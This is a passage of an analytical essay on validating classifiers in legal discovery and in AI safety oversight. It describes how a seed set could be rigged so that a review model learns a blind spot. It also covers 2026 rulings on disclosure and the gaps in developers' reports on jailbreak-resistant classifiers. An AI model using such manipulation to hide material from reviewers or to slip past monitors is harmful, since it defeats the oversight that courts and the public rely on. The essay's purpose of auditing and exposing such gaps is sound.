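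The objection is strongest for documents that a lawyer picked by hand. Facciola and Favro accepted that a random sample would probably not qualify for protection, but added that a lawyer's decisions about the documents in it might. The protection is somewhat perverse for anyone looking for blind spots, because it covers hand-picked seed sets, which are more likely than random ones to leave out whatever the lawyer didn't think of.

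### How someone could rig a seed set

Guha and colleagues looked at what a dishonest lawyer could do. Their main example comes from a patent dispute in which Qualcomm failed to hand over 21 emails from a standards group's mailing list. The real case involved no trained model, but they show how lawyers could have used one to hide the emails. The lawyers would put relevant patent emails in the seed set, then fill the irrelevant half with messages from other mailing lists. The model might then learn to classify mailing-list emails as irrelevant, including the 21 that matter.

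Every label in this seed set is correct, so an opponent who checked the documents one by one would find no mistakes. To find the blind spot, the opponent would have to notice what the irrelevant documents have in common. An honest team could easily build the same set by accident, and Guha and colleagues say that intent is nearly impossible to establish.

Even a random seed set can be manipulated. Someone could make 1,000 backup copies of each irrelevant mailing-list email, so that a random sample would contain many of them. Removing duplicates before sampling prevents this.

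To test how long a gap might last, they hid one relevant document, the notes of a standards meeting, among 1,329 irrelevant emails and posts. They trained a model on a different relevant document and had it choose one item at a time for labelling. The model confidently rejected the notes until about the 400th round. Stopping the review at round 300 would have been a serious failure because it would have missed the notes, but finding them by reading the collection in random order would have taken about 665 documents on average. The experiment used one simple model and one target, so it shows that stopping early can miss a relevant document but doesn't measure how often that happens.

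Despite these risks, Guha and colleagues don't favour routinely handing over the training documents, because they worry about the cost of the resulting disputes. They prefer recall figures for separate groups of documents, but concede that these may be impractical when relevant documents are rare. They also propose giving an independent expert access to the system and its data under a duty of confidentiality. This would avoid most of the work-product problem, because the expert could report a gap without showing the opponent the lawyer's choices.

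### The worry about rare facts

People who receive the documents have a further reason to distrust a single recall figure. Roitblat argued that the documents missed at 80% recall seldom contain anything new, and put the chance of missing a given fact at 2.6%. Buchanan, Forrest and Webber (a plaintiffs' lawyer, an analyst and a statistician) replied in *FOMO and eDiscovery* (2019) that a case has many facts. If there are 100, each with a 2.6% chance of being missed, the chance of missing at least one is 93%.

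They also simulated a search for 300 facts, some common and some very rare. When relevant documents turned up at random, finding every fact typically took about 10,500 of them. They then made each fact more likely to turn up again every time the search found it, to imitate a model that searches for more of what it has already found. With this change, the search typically missed 70 of the 300 facts after 10,500 relevant documents.

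The size of the second effect depends on an arbitrary assumption. By the end of the simulation, about 95% of the chance of finding a fact comes from earlier finds and 5% from how common it originally was. Common facts also never run out, so the simulation is closer to training a classifier on endless traffic than to a legal review of a fixed collection of documents.

Their practical experience may be more persuasive. When they receive documents, they use keyword searches and other methods to check those their own model ranks low, and they say this "virtually always" finds something useful. They give the example of an email exchange in which one Merck executive told another that a warning label for the painkiller Vioxx was "ugly cubed". They think a model would probably rank this exchange low, yet lawyers used it in a dozen or more trials.

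### The rulings of 2026

Courts were still divided in the summer of 2026, and their cases now involved generative AI as well. On June 30, in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, a magistrate judge in California refused to make LinkedIn disclose elusion estimates for Relativity's generative review tool, aiR. In *When the AI Is the Reviewer*, Berman, Ghavi and colleagues (2026) explain that the plaintiffs first had to identify a specific deficiency in the documents they had received. Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) calls this the right result because the same rule applies to every method of review.

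The rule protects companies from speculative demands, but it is hard to satisfy when the problem is a blind spot. The plaintiffs had to show a deficiency to get the elusion estimate, which is one of the few things that could have revealed one. LinkedIn had also used 25 search strings to choose which documents the tool would review, so a sample of the tool's rejections would have missed everything those searches left out. The judge did order the two sides to discuss the search strings. The order is nonprecedential, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR*.

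Two days later, another magistrate judge in the same district reached nearly the opposite result on disclosure in *FTC v. Uber*. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) suspected that Uber's reviewers were defining relevance too narrowly, and it wanted their earliest decisions to see whether there had been problems from the start. eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026) reports that the judge ordered Uber to hand over 300 randomly chosen documents that its reviewers had marked non-responsive in the initial seed set. Uber had argued that the documents were work product. The judge replied that the same logic would protect the responsive documents, so no review would ever produce anything.

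A sample of 300 rejected seed documents is a good test for widespread mistakes. If 1% of the rejected documents are wrongly labelled, the sample has a 95% chance of including at least one. If 0.1% are, the chance is 26%. The sample can't directly reveal a kind of document that never entered the seed set. A safety team that built its seed set by searching for violent words could show an inspector 300 correctly labelled harmless messages and still have no coded threats in the set.

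On July 10, a federal judge in Washington, D.C., went further in a case about the administration of class action settlements. According to eDiscovery Today's *Court Agrees with Plaintiffs on Most Disputed Items* (2026), the judge ruled that the parties may use technology-assisted review only if they agree on a protocol in advance, and that they must validate the results. Otherwise, the judge wrote, "discovery would be a black box".

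Whether to disclose the first human judgement is also a question when that judgement is a written prompt. According to ACEDS's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate*, LinkedIn said that it used no seed or training set, so an opponent who wanted to see the first human judgement would have had to ask for the prompt. Berman and colleagues advise lawyers to treat prompts as work product. But Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) describes a ruling in which a district judge held that the other side was entitled to see the prompts an expert's team had used to choose her documents, because they were part of the basis for her opinions. Nobody had kept a complete record of those prompts. The ruling concerns expert witnesses, who have special disclosure duties, so it may not extend to prompts that lawyers write for ordinary document review.

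FTC instructions appear to set a minimum of 75% for both recall and precision, and to require companies that use AI review to disclose the model and all their prompts. Robinson (2026), in *Five great reads on cyber, data, and legal discovery for November 2026*, relays this from a law firm's account, and Robinson's publication found no public copy of the instructions.

### What AI developers disclose

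Outsiders have no comparable way to demand information about most oversight classifiers, so they depend on what developers choose to publish. The accounts discussed earlier disclose different information.

| Account | First examples | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation classifier (Markov and colleagues) | Sources and numbers of public, synthetic and real examples | Precision and recall, summarised by category, on a sample of real traffic |
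| Google's ad classifiers (Krause and Chang) | How a prompt produces the first labels | Agreement with experts on ads near the boundary |
| Anthropic's 2025 classifiers (Sharma and colleagues) | Types of rule, but not the number of examples for each subject | Share of test attempts on chemical weapons that got through |
| Anthropic's 2026 system (Cunningham and colleagues) | Same general method | Share of about 7,000 attempts by human testers that got through |

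OpenAI's figures are the closest to an elusion test because they come from ordinary traffic, but a classifier can score well on a category and still miss a subgroup within it. Anthropic's figures are better evidence about determined attackers but weaker evidence about harms that the testers weren't asked to try. An outsider couldn't determine from the results in the table whether these classifiers miss coded threats.

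Developers have good reasons to keep some of this private. Seed messages may come from real users, and a detailed list of forbidden weapons questions could help someone find one that isn't on it. This resembles the work-product objection, except that disclosure could harm the public rather than a client. Guha and colleagues propose an independent expert for lawsuits, and that approach would work well here too. An auditor could read the rules and the first examples in confidence, run subgroup tests that the developer hasn't seen, and choose a random sample of passed messages for people to label. The public report could then give the number of messages read and the number of misses in each category.

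### What the rules require

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires online platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. It doesn't specify that these must include an estimate of the harmful posts the system let through, so a platform could rely largely on successful appeals, which mostly reveal false alarms.

The EU's AI Act is more specific about training data. For high-risk systems, it requires developers to look for gaps and biases in their data and to document how they selected and labelled it. The documentation is for regulators, not the public. High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring, but wouldn't normally include a filter on a general chatbot. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying these duties. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard that auditors use to certify how organisations manage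 AI, includes controls on the quality, origin and preparation of data, but sets no minimum recall for a classifier.

A numerical minimum like the FTC's would be hard to apply to rare harms. According to the law firm, companies must measure recall to within 3 percentage points at 95% confidence. At 75% recall, this takes a random sample containing about 800 relevant items. If 1% of a service's messages were harmful, people would have to label 80,000 random messages. At the 0.017% rate that OpenAI's team found for hateful content with threats, they would have to label about 4.7 million.
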